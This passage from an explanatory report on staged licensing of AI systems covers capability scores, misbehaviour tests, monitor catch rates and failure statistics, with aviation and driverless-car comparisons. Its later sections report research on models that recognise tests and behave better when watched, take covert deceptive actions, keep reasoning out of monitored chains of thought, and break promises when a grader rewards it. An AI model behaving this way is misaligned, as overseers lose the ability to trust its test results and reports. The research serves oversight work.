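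The scores are fairly precise for this kind of measure. Epoch AI puts o1 at 142.7 (90% interval 140.9 to 143.7) and o3 at 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5). The top score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so an interval three points wide covers two to three months of progress. A limit based on these scores would need a rule for models whose interval extends both above and below it.

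Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number oversimplifies. Developers can train for particular benchmarks without making the model better at anything else, and few benchmarks reflect how messy real work is. A regulator also can't use the index to judge how dangerous a model is, because two models with the same score might differ greatly in their ability to help someone make a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum describes a more direct test of that ability, in which novices attempt a simulated sequence of steps with and without the model's help. The difference in their success rates measures how much the model helps.

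Comparison between developers depends on who computes the score. Anthropic's version draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and outsiders can't recalculate it. Its scores also aren't directly comparable with Epoch's public ones, according to notes titled *Epoch AI*. Measurement remains difficult even with better methods. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

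Some developers and officials prefer to measure the computing power used in training because it is easy to define. But Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A rule that applied only above that number would have missed them.

#### AI that helps to build AI

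Kaplan also wants developers to track how much AI speeds up AI research, because a developer whose models do the research could gain capability faster than people can check it. Since August, Claude has led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development and taken some part in more than 90%, according to Infobae.

A regulator can't use this figure to calculate how much faster the research goes, because Claude may lead many small jobs while people remain the bottleneck on the large ones. The figure is still useful as a trend within one company. If it doubled in six months, a regulator might want more frequent reviews. The figure hardly matters for the renewal agent.

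### Measuring the safeguards

#### Misbehaviour rates

The most direct measure of a model's behaviour is how often it does something it shouldn't. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tests of whether agents get around restrictions, hide that they failed at a task, take destructive actions or obey unauthorised requests from other agents. A fixed set of tests lets the developer compare successive models. OpenAI also uses AI agents to search for new kinds of misbehaviour and turns some of their findings into further tests.

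A model's failure rate depends heavily on the test cases. If testers design every case to tempt the model, a failure rate of 3% does not imply that it will fail 3% of the time in ordinary work. The rate may still be useful for comparing the model with the previous one. A developer can also lower the rate by adding easy cases, so the licence should keep the mix of cases fixed.

Anthropic gives its models an automated score for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended. According to IT之家, the scores fall as the pretrained models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This appears to support Kaplan's view that holding back pretraining might be counterproductive, but he cautions that newer models are also better at recognising tests.

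#### Monitorability

Monitorability is how reliably overseers can tell what a model is doing and why. To measure it, testers can get a model to do something forbidden and count how often a monitor reading its chain of thought notices. They can also ask the model to keep certain things out of its chain of thought, since a model that does this easily could hide its reasons from a monitor.

The trend here is less encouraging. Kaplan accepts that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.1 is also better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought on request. Kaplan still thinks developers can track specific offences, such as breaking out of a restricted environment or tampering with a test, if they strengthen the monitoring models along with the models they monitor.

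A model can misbehave less often while its remaining misbehaviour becomes harder to detect. A regulator that looked only at the misbehaviour rate would count this as progress, even though the model was becoming harder to supervise. A licence for a frontier model therefore needs a separate minimum for monitorability.

#### Coverage, speed and error rates

Monitoring fails if the monitor doesn't check an action, misjudges it or checks it too late. Suppose a monitor checks 95% of the renewal agent's decisions, recognises 80% of the harmful errors among them, and in 90% of those cases raises the alarm before the pharmacy dispenses the tablets. It prevents 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 68% of the harmful errors. A developer that reported only the 95% figure would be accurate but would mislead people about how many harmful errors the monitor prevents.

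The monitor's false alarm rate also matters. Suppose 1 decision in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor checks every decision, catches 80% of the harmful ones, and wrongly flags 1 harmless decision in 1,000. A million decisions would then produce about 80 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones. With about 93% of alarms false, reviewers may start to skim them.

Anthropic's monitoring figures cover more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at the same time on its internal platform. The company tracks coverage, latency (the delay before the monitoring responds) and how often monitors escalate a case. Its systems blocked about 1 in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A separate system examines certain records afterwards and flags one or two cases per 1,000. According to Infobae, Anthropic believes that individual agents rarely misbehave, but that a bad decision could do more damage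 as automation increases.

The blocking rate alone can't show whether that reassurance is justified. If there were no false alarms, 1 block in 47,000 decisions could mean either that agents misbehave in 1 decision in 47,000 and the monitor catches everything, or that they misbehave in 1 in 4,700 and it catches a tenth. Planted errors, like those in the renewal agent's review queue, would distinguish the two. A licence should require the catch rate and the false alarm rate, and treat the number of blocks as background.

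### Checking a surrogate measure against harm

The regulator should measure harm per renewal. If injuries fall from 6 a month to 4 while the number of renewals halves, injuries per renewal have risen by a third. Physicians also make mistakes, so the regulator needs to know how often ordinary renewals injure people for comparison. The count of harm should also include errors that a physician catches, as it does in the renewal agent's licence.

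Once a regulator has some reliable data on harm, it can check whether a surrogate belongs in the licence. Changes in the surrogate should have predicted changes in harm across several past systems. Improvement in both over the same period is not enough, since most things improve together in a competent company. The figures below are for five invented versions of the renewal agent.

| Version | Agreement with physicians | Errors on invented patients, per 10,000 | Harmful errors in use, per 10,000 |
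|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 40 | 12 |
| 2 | 94% | 30 | 9 |
| 3 | 96% | 33 | 10 |
| 4 | 97% | 20 | 6 |
| 5 | 98% | 24 | 7 |

Agreement with physicians rose with every version, including versions 3 and 5, when harmful errors increased, perhaps because the physicians were getting used to the agent. Errors on invented patients rose and fell with harmful errors in use, and every version had about 0.3 harmful errors in use for each error in the test. Both surrogates look good if one compares only the first version with the last.

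Four changes are not many. A worthless measure that moved up or down at random would match the direction of harm all four times with a probability of 1 in 16. The next step is to make a prediction. If version 6 makes 10 errors on the invented patients, it should make about 3 in use, and the regulator should write that down before the version goes out. It also needs similar data from other developers before applying the measure to them, and another check once the measure is in licences. People find ways to improve a number they are rewarded for, and a surrogate that worked when nobody cared about it may stop working. (Drug regulators have the same worry about approving a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours.)

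Very few studies of this kind exist for AI, and the closest ones don't use harm as the outcome. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six ways to predict how well AI agents would do on benchmarks. Some predicted the scores directly from a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. Others first predicted an intermediate measure, such as a rating based on human preferences, and used that to predict the scores. The study backtested the methods by making forecasts from earlier data and comparing them with later results. Backtesting is the right procedure, but the outcome being predicted was another capability score.

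OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* compared gains on a benchmark of work tasks with growth in customers' use of the most advanced models. Across 19 kinds of business department, larger gains went with faster growth, with a correlation of 0.34. Squaring that figure shows that the gains account for about 12% of the variation in growth. A safety measure linked this weakly to harm would be a bad basis for a licence.

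OpenAI's alignment work comes closest to showing that a safety test predicts harm. In one study, models that did better on a test of whether they respect warnings also tended to do better in production. Some models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, so the test ranked models better than it predicted how often they would misbehave. A regulator could use such a test to choose between two versions, but not to show that either meets a limit of 1 in 10,000. The study also measured misbehaviour rather than injury, and most ignored warnings probably injure nobody.

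Studies are lacking because serious harm is rare, developers hold most of the records, and a model is often obsolete before anyone has enough data on it. A licensing programme could fix some of these problems by requiring every developer to report test results and harm for each version in a standard format. Until then, regulators should accept surrogate measures only for approval to the early stages, where use is tightly limited, and base the final criterion on observed errors whenever they can count them safely.

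The ratings below are judgements and assume the regulator can see the developer's internal data. For the renewal agent, harmful errors should be the main measure and the monitor's catch rate the second. For a frontier model, the regulator needs a capability score, misbehaviour tests and a minimum level of monitorability, because the worst harms are too severe to wait for and count.

| Measure | Relevance to safety | Comparability between developers | Resistance to gaming | Ease of checking |
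|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of computing power spent on safety | Low | Low; companies classify work differently | Low; they can relabel it | Medium; needs internal records |
| Pretraining loss | Medium, as an early warning of capability | Low, unless all use the same text and units | Low | Medium; needs the pretrained model |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Medium; shows how strong safeguards must be | High for the public version | Medium; developers can train for benchmarks | High for released models |
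| Share of AI research led by AI | Medium for frontier developers, otherwise low | Low | Low | Low |
| Misbehaviour rate in tests | High, if the tests resemble real use | Medium; needs common tests | Low if the developer knows the tests, otherwise medium | High for an evaluator with access |
| Monitorability | High for autonomous agents | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Monitor's catch rate and speed on planted cases | High | Medium; depends on how hard the cases are | High if an outsider plants them | Medium |
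| Harmful errors in use | Very high | Medium; needs one definition and similar patients | Medium; developers can under-report | Low; needs full records and independent physicians |

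## Calculating how much evidence each stage needs

The main measure of the renewal agent's safety is its rate of harmful errors, and a good agent makes very few. A regulator therefore has to judge it on small counts, such as 4 errors in 20,000 renewals, which depend partly on luck. The regulator can use fairly simple statistics to work out how much evidence such a count provides and how large each stage has to be.

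### A record with no failures

Suppose each renewal independently has a probability p of containing a harmful error. The chance that n renewals in a row contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. For 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%:

e^(−np) ≤ 0.05, so np ≥ ln 20 ≈ 3, and n ≥ 3/p.

Showing with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful errors is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 renewals without such an error. At 99% confidence, the multiplier rises from 3 to 4.6, so the agent would need about 46,000.

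The same rule is a reason not to widen access too fast. After n cases without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 3/n, so a next stage k times as large could have 3k failures on average. If the agent has handled 20,000 renewals without a death, that record alone can't rule out 30 deaths in the next 200,000.

### A record with some failures

Most real records contain failures. If a stage produces m failures on average, the Poisson probability of exactly k failures is e^(−m) × mᵏ / k!. When k failures are observed, the 95% upper bound on m is the value at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% probability. For one failure, the equation is e^(−m)(1 + m) = 0.05, which gives m = 4.74. Dividing this value by the number of cases gives an upper bound on the failure rate.

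| Failures observed | Upper bound on m | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 63,000 |
| 4 | 9.15 | 91,500 |
| 12 | 19.44 | 194,400 |

Suppose physicians find 12 harmful errors in the 20,000 renewals of stage 1. The observed rate is 6 in 10,000 and the upper bound is 19.44 / 20,000, or 9.7 in 10,000. The milestone is 10 in 10,000, so the agent passes, but it would have failed with a thirteenth error, which would have raised the bound to 10.3. The developer then corrects the agent, and physicians find 4 harmful errors in the 20,000 renewals of stage 2. The observed rate is 2 in 10,000 and the upper bound is 4.6, just below the milestone of 5.

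Stage 2 is rather small for its purpose. An agent with a true error rate of 2 in 10,000 is well below the limit, yet it has only a 63% chance of making 4 errors or fewer. If the regulator doubled the stage to 40,000 renewals and allowed 12 errors, this agent would pass 94% of the time, while an agent at the limit would still have no more than a 5% chance of passing.

These bounds also assume that reviewers find every harmful error. If they found only 90% of them in stage 1, the corrected bound would be 9.7 / 0.9 = 10.8, and the agent would fail.

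### Improving, predicting improvement and meeting the standard

The observed error rate fell by two-thirds between the stages. The developer might claim that the agent has improved, that it will improve again, and that it will soon meet the final criterion, but each claim needs different evidence.

If the true rate had stayed the same, each of the 16 errors would have been equally likely to fall in either stage, like a coin toss. The chance of 4 or fewer landing in stage 2 is 2,517 / 65,536, or about 0.04. That is modest evidence of improvement. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.08 to 1.10, so the true change could be anything from a fall of more than 90% to a slight rise. (The interval can include "no change" despite the 0.04 because it allows for surprises in both directions.)

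Passing both milestones also does not prove that an agent has improved. One with an error rate of 2 in 10,000 from the first day would almost certainly pass stage 1 and would then have the same 63% chance of passing stage 2.

#### Extending the trend

If the rate falls by two-thirds again, it will be 0.67 in 10,000 in stage 3. But two points fit many curves. Engineers who test and repair machines often use reliability-growth models, which describe how failures become rarer as people find and fix their causes. In a common one, based on a pattern that James Duane described in 1964, the total number of failures grows as a power of total use:

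total failures = a × (total use)ᵇ, where b below 1 means improvement.

The agent had made 12 errors after 20,000 renewals and 16 after 40,000, so b = ln(16/12) / ln 2 = 0.415. The model then predicts about 19 errors after 60,000 renewals, or about 3 in the next 20,000. That rate of 1.5 in 10,000 misses the final criterion, while the other forecast of 0.67 in 10,000 meets it, even though both forecasts fit the data perfectly.

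The model assumes that the mix of cases stays the same, that people detect failures equally well throughout, and that repairs keep working at a steady pace. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) warn in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* that the last assumption may not hold for machine learning, because attempts to remove defects might make the failure rate fluctuate without any lasting decline. Retraining the renewal agent to catch one drug interaction could easily make it worse at catching another.

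#### Passing the final test

Even if the optimistic forecast is right, the agent will probably fail its final test. At 0.67 errors per 10,000 renewals, it would make 4.2 errors on average in a test of 63,000 renewals. The test allows at most 2, so the agent's chance of passing is about 21%.

| True rate per 10,000 | 0 errors in 30,000 | At most 1 in 47,400 | At most 2 in 63,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
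| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.67 | 14% | 18% | 21% |
| 0.33 | 37% | 53% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 74% | 92% | 97% |

The test would need about 470,000 renewals to give the agent with a rate of 0.67 an 80% chance of passing. A developer that wants to pass a smaller test has to build an agent several times better than the standard, because a small test can't distinguish an agent slightly inside the limit from one slightly outside it.

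In stage 3, only renewals in the physicians' random sample count toward these totals. If the sample is 10%, a test that needs 63,000 reviewed cases takes 630,000 renewals, or about 6,000 a week for the full 24 months. If the agent hadn't improved since stage 2, about 126 of those renewals would be harmful. Reviewing half of all cases would cut that number to about 25, so reviewing a smaller share to save physicians' time exposes patients to more risk.

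### Looking at the results more than once

The developer has to choose one of the three final tests in advance. Suppose it instead checks for 0 errors at 30,000 renewals, then for at most 1 at 47,400, then for at most 2 at 63,000, and applies for approval as soon as it passes. An agent with an error rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would have a 5% chance of passing any one test, but about a 9% chance of passing at least one. Additional checks would raise that chance further.

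The licence lets the developer repeat a stage, which has the same effect. If the developer's correction doesn't improve the agent, an agent at the limit has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt, or almost 10% over two attempts.

A simple remedy for three looks is to give each a third of the 5%. The tests then become no errors in about 41,000 renewals, at most 1 error in 60,500 renewals and at most 2 errors in 78,000. For continuous monitoring, the regulator can use a sequential test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It compares how likely the results are under two error rates, the target of 0.2 in 10,000 and the limit of 1 in 10,000. Each renewal without an error slightly raises the ratio of the first likelihood to the second, and each error divides it by five. The regulator approves the agent once the ratio reaches 20.

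This works out to about 37,500 clean renewals, plus about 20,100 more for each error. An agent at or above the limit has at most a 5% chance of ever passing, even if the regulator checks after every renewal. This protection requires 7,500 extra renewals from an agent that makes no errors.

Stopping early because of harm needs no such correction, since it can't help a bad agent win approval. In stage 1, the regulator can act on the thirteenth harmful error without waiting for the remaining renewals.

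### When the model or its users change

These calculations all assume that the agent and its patients stay the same. Bishop and colleagues point out that if the developer can convincingly show that an update doesn't reduce safety, the old record can count as the new version's own. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes more recent methods for doing this, including one for when there is little data from after the change.

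It is hard to show that a change did no harm. Suppose the developer runs the stage 2 agent and its successor on 30,000 stored requests and finds no harmful error that only the new version makes. By the zero-failure rule, the rate of such errors is below 1 in 10,000. The new version's total error rate can't exceed the old version's rate plus this amount, so it is at most 4.6 + 1.0 = 5.6 in 10,000. That is above the stage 2 milestone, even though the comparison found no new harmful errors. With 100,000 stored requests, the sum would be 4.9 in 10,000. But each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the regulator can have only 90% confidence in their sum.

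Even if the agent hasn't changed since stage 2, counting that stage toward the final criterion would hurt the developer. With 4 errors already recorded, the agent would need 91,500 renewals in total, which means completing 71,500 more without an error. The licence should state beforehand whether old results count, because otherwise the developer will include them only when they help.

A change of users can matter as much as a change of model. Suppose that 2,000 of the stage 2 renewals were for patients over 75, and that these included two of the four errors. The error rate was 10 in 10,000 for older patients and about 1 in 10,000 for everyone else. If half of the stage 3 renewals are for older patients, the overall rate will rise from 2 to 5.6 in 10,000, even though the agent hasn't changed. The regulator could predict this by calculating a rate for each group, but two errors in 2,000 cases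 leave an upper bound of 31 in 10,000 for the older group. The regulator would need far more cases from that group before letting the agent serve many older patients.

The cases may also depend on one another. An agent that overlooks a patient's kidney disease when renewing one drug will probably overlook it when renewing her other three. Twenty thousand renewals for 5,000 patients therefore provide less evidence than one renewal each for 20,000 patients.

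### How much more use a safe record can justify

The zero-failure rule treats a well-built system and a careless one alike. Bishop and colleagues offer a way to include what an assessor knew about the system before anyone used it. They start with the probability P, in the assessor's judgement, that the system is free of any fault that could cause a mishap. If it does have such a fault, let s be the chance that it would still have got through its record so far without one. The chance that it also gets through a further period k times as long is

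(P + (1 − P) × s^(k+1)) / (P + (1 − P) × s).

Nobody knows s, so Bishop and colleagues use the value that gives the lowest result. A very frequent fault would already have shown itself, and a very rare one would probably stay hidden, so the worst case is a fault of intermediate frequency. With P = 0.92 and k = 5, the worst value of s is about 0.7, and the result is about 95%. An assessor who was 92% confident at the start can therefore be 95% confident of no mishap during five times as much use as the system has already had. They call this period the confidence horizon.

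| Initial confidence that the system has no dangerous fault | Further use with 95% confidence of no mishap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 times past use |
| 82% | 1 times past use |
| 92% | 5 times past use |
| 95% | 100 times past use |

In one example, an assessor has 80% initial confidence and wants 90% confidence that no mishap will occur while a company tests driverless cars. These figures support three times as much further use as the cars have already had without a mishap. The company could run one car for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third. If no mishap occurred, those 13 car-months would support 39 more, which nine cars would use up in about 4.3 months.

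The table also shows how strongly the result depends on the initial judgement. Raising initial confidence from 92% to 95% multiplies the permitted use by 20, yet few assessors could tell those two levels apart. A developer would naturally argue for 95%. The regulator should require it to justify the number with evidence that exists before use, such as design reviews and simulations, because the public bears the risk if the number is too high.

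The method works only if the system and its mix of uses stay the same, and a single mishap removes the confidence built up so far. It also suits simple systems best, because few people could believe that a large learned system has no dangerous faults. However, Bishop and colleagues show that it is enough to believe the fault rate is too low to matter over the period in question. The renewal agent has already made harmful errors, so the method can't cover those. It could apply to a simple separate safeguard, such as a filter that blocks every drug outside the licensed list.

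### Twin-engine airliners

Aviation regulators have widened access in stages since the 1980s, based on measured failure rates. American rules had generally kept two-engine airliners within an hour's flight of a suitable airport because of concerns about reliability (Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *Airworthiness standards*). In 1985 the FAA began to let some fly farther under a closely monitored programme called ETOPS (FAA, 2003).

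Current FAA rules require the world fleet of an aircraft and engine combination to have logged 250,000 engine-hours in service before the normal approval for flights up to 120 minutes from an airport. The fleet must also have had no more than 0.05 in-flight engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours over the latest 12 months. Once airlines have made the required corrections, the fleet must keep that rate at or below 0.02. The rules FAA (2007) adopted also set the limit at 0.02 for flights up to 180 minutes from an airport, and generally at 0.01 beyond that. Defense Daily reported that the fleet's rate had reached about 0.01 by the time twin-engine aircraft were routinely flying 180 minutes from an airport.

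Engine shutdowns are common enough to count. A fleet at the first limit, 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, would have about 12 in 250,000 engine-hours. The 95% upper confidence bound on the rate would then be 0.078 per 1,000 hours, so 12 shutdowns are too many to conclude at that confidence level that the rate is below the limit. The FAA can accept a looser standard because the aircraft can fly on its other engine and the FAA keeps checking the rate after approval.

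The main danger is losing both engines, which is far too rare to measure this way, but regulators can estimate it from the shutdown rate. On an eight-hour flight, two engines run for a total of 16 hours, so at a rate of 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, the chance of a shutdown is 0.0008. The chance that the other engine then fails during a two-hour diversion is 0.0001. Multiplying the two chances gives about 1 double failure in 12 million flights. With a shutdown rate of 0.01 and a three-hour diversion, it is about 1 in 200 million, so the more reliable engines more than make up for the longer diversion.

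This estimate assumes that the engines fail independently, which isn't true if a mechanic makes the same mistake on both. The renewal agent's errors and its monitor's misses are likely to be related too, especially if the agent and monitor run on the same model, so a regulator can't just multiply their failure rates.

### What driverless miles can settle

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) applied the zero-failure rule to driverless cars. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating a similar death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much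 more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one could be enough to show that driverless cars do no worse on injuries.

Stronger initial confidence can reduce the mileage needed. Bishop and colleagues cite Bayesian work, including *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), in which 69 million miles without a death would be enough, but only if the assessor started out 90% confident that the cars were already 100 times safer than the target.

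Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly RAND's figure. This doesn't show that its cars cause fewer deaths, because at least one person has died in a crash involving a Waymo. The news site tucson.com reported in *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell, and another car then hit him. This death counts because Waymo's comparisons include crashes regardless of fault. With one fatal crash, the upper bound is 4.74 / 271.3 million, or 1.75 per 100 million miles, which is above RAND's benchmark. To meet that benchmark, Waymo would have needed to drive about 435 million miles with no second death. Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths.

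The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers would have had on similar streets, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. The upper bound for 3 observed crashes is 7.75, so if the human benchmark is right, the true reduction is at least about 87%. For crashes with any reported injury, the reduction is 82%.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), supports the general picture. It found that over about 50 million miles driven between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police. In Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little, its crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but this difference could easily be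 due to chance.

The data leave several other questions open:

- **Freeways.** Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, and the company paused its freeway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites.
- **The newest software.** Waymo pools all its versions. If the latest had driven 20 million miles without a serious-injury crash, that record would show only that its rate was at least 30% below the human one.
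- **Careful drivers.** The benchmark includes drunk and distracted people. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, adds that half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with limits below 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% for human drivers.
- **Crashes that Waymos cause without touching anyone.** Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV that tried to drive around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touches its car.
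- **Other companies.** They must report crashes but not mileage, so nobody outside can calculate their crash rates.

A regulator could reasonably use these figures to let Waymo expand on city streets, but it should be more cautious about relying on them for freeways or for the first day of a major software update.

### Failures too rare to appear in testing

A failure that happens once in 10 million uses has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million uses, but it should happen about 100 times in a billion. Ruling it out by the zero-failure rule would take 30 million clean cases, which may be more than the renewal agent handles in its lifetime. A popular language model can receive billions of queries a day, so even very rare failures are a practical problem.

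In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from a small test. A model's answers vary, so a query it refuses once might get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. The researchers estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each query, either by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful text. A query can therefore provide evidence of danger even if the model never gives a harmful answer during the test.

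They then look at the riskiest queries. The worst query tends to become more dangerous as the number of queries grows, and the negative natural logarithm of its probability of a harmful answer shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each tenfold increase. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 100 million chance of a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in a million chance. The negative logarithm has fallen by a quarter, from 18.4 to 13.8. Two more falls of a quarter bring it to 7.8, so the worst of 100,000 queries should have a chance of about 1 in 2,400. The method fits a line to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extends it.

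Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which extrapolated from all the queries together, was too low 72% of the time. They also forecast how often models given different instructions would choose multiple-choice answers such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, again more accurately than the simpler method.

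An error of up to tenfold is acceptable in an early warning but too large for a final criterion of 1 in 10,000. The tests also extended the forecasts to at most 1,000 times as many queries, and drew the small and large sets of queries from the same source. But real users change what they ask, and people who want harmful answers learn from their failures. The forecasts depend on the model behaving the same way in tests as in use.

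Later research has improved the inputs to such forecasts more than it has tested the forecasts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the chance of a harmful answer to a single query with fewer samples. It steers the model so that harmful answers appear more often, then corrects the estimate for the steering. This could reduce the sampling that forecasts need, but it doesn't test whether the forecasts are accurate in real use.

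A staged licence could provide that test. Before each stage, the developer would file a forecast of the worst failures it expects at the new volume, and the regulator would later compare the forecast with what happened. A developer that underestimated those failures twice would have to accept a smaller next stage.

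## Checking that better test results mean better behaviour

Even a test with many cases can mislead a regulator, because a model may behave better in the test than in ordinary use. Its score can improve from one version to the next while it stays just as dangerous to the people who rely on it. This can happen if the developer trained the model on material like the test, or picked whichever version happened to score best. It can also happen if the model has evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, and behaves differently when it does.

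### How a score improves without the system becoming safer

Training to the test often starts as good engineering. If a developer turns each mistake physicians catch into a permanent test and trains the agent until it passes, the test set will come to consist largely of mistakes the developer has already corrected. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post for OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a similar cycle and warn that it never corrects misbehaviour that occurs only where nobody is monitoring the model, and may even favour it.

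Choosing the version with the best test score can mislead a developer even if no version was trained on the test. Suppose the developer builds 20 versions of the agent, each with a true rate of 10 harmful errors per 10,000 renewals, and tests each on 10,000 invented requests. Some will do better than others by luck, and there is about a 75% chance that the best one makes 5 errors or fewer. The developer would then report half the true error rate or less. If it tested that version on 10,000 new requests, it should expect about 10 errors. A regulator should therefore ask how many versions the developer tried, and count only results from cases the developer did not use to choose between them.

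Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of the tests it recognises and 2% of those it doesn't.

| Share of tests recognised | Measured misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 × 0.1% + 0.40 × 2% = 0.86% |
| 95% | 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.195%, or about 0.20% |

The score improves by 77%, but the model behaves the same as before when it doesn't recognise a situation as a test. If ordinary use rarely looks like a test, users still face a rate of about 2%. The rate measured in the test was about half of that before and is now a tenth of it.

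An evaluator who knew which tests the model had recognised could look only at the others. But in 1,000 tests, the number of unrecognised ones would fall from 400 to 50, and the expected number of failures among them from 8 to 1. One failure in 50 tests is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 9%. The model may also recognise the most extreme scenarios most easily, so that the two groups of tests differ in other ways too. To measure the effect of recognition, researchers have to vary it while keeping the rest of the test the same.

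### The attempt to train out covert actions

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, tried to stop models from taking covert actions. It defines these as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. They trained o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of principles against deception and reason about them before acting. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations covering more than 180 situations. Different researchers had built these evaluations, using different methods, so that the tests wouldn't resemble the training.

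After training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The tests were new to the models, so the drop is unlikely to be the result of simply training to the test. But covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from a model's chain of thought, and rarer when they added such remarks. The training had also made the models more likely to notice tests.

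o3's ability to recognise tests probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. If its behaviour in unrecognised tests hadn't changed, the share of such tests would have had to fall by about 97% to produce the new score. On a separate set of conversations resembling ordinary use, the training reduced deception from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI cautions that the two measurements aren't directly comparable, but a regulator would be wiser to expect deception in ordinary use to halve than to fall thirtyfold.

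Schoen and Nitishinskaya later studied where o3's awareness of being tested came from. They examined versions of the model from before any safety training, when the developer was using reinforcement learning only to make it more capable. Across these versions, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training included no such tests. The model also did more metagaming, their term for reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee its work.

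Between that point and o3's release, the model's misconduct on a test about falsifying records fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and its metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. This could mean that the model had learned to be honest, or that it had stopped writing down its reasoning about graders. OpenAI was still working on a way to tell these apart. On another test, about deliberately underperforming, misconduct rose from 1.7% to 10.8% and metagaming from 23.5% to 54.5%.

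Figures for newer models are equally ambiguous. According to Forkast, Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may detect fewer tests, or it may just mention them less often.

### Models that side with their grader

A model can also learn to do whatever earns reward from its grader, which is usually an automated program that scores the model's work during training. As long as the grader rewards honesty, such a model behaves exactly like an honest one, so an ordinary test can't tell them apart. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what models had learned about their grader.

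The researchers took versions of o3 from different points in its training, again without safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents, such as news articles and memos, which said that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and that OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers used documents because a capable model might suspect a test if its instructions described the grader. Both copies then faced a task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

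| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what the grader rewarded than the early version's did, but an evaluator who saw only the 9% would have thought the late version was much more honest. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the late versions also sided with the grader over users or leaders more than the early versions did. In those evaluations, the documents disagreed about harmless matters such as which quotation marks to use.

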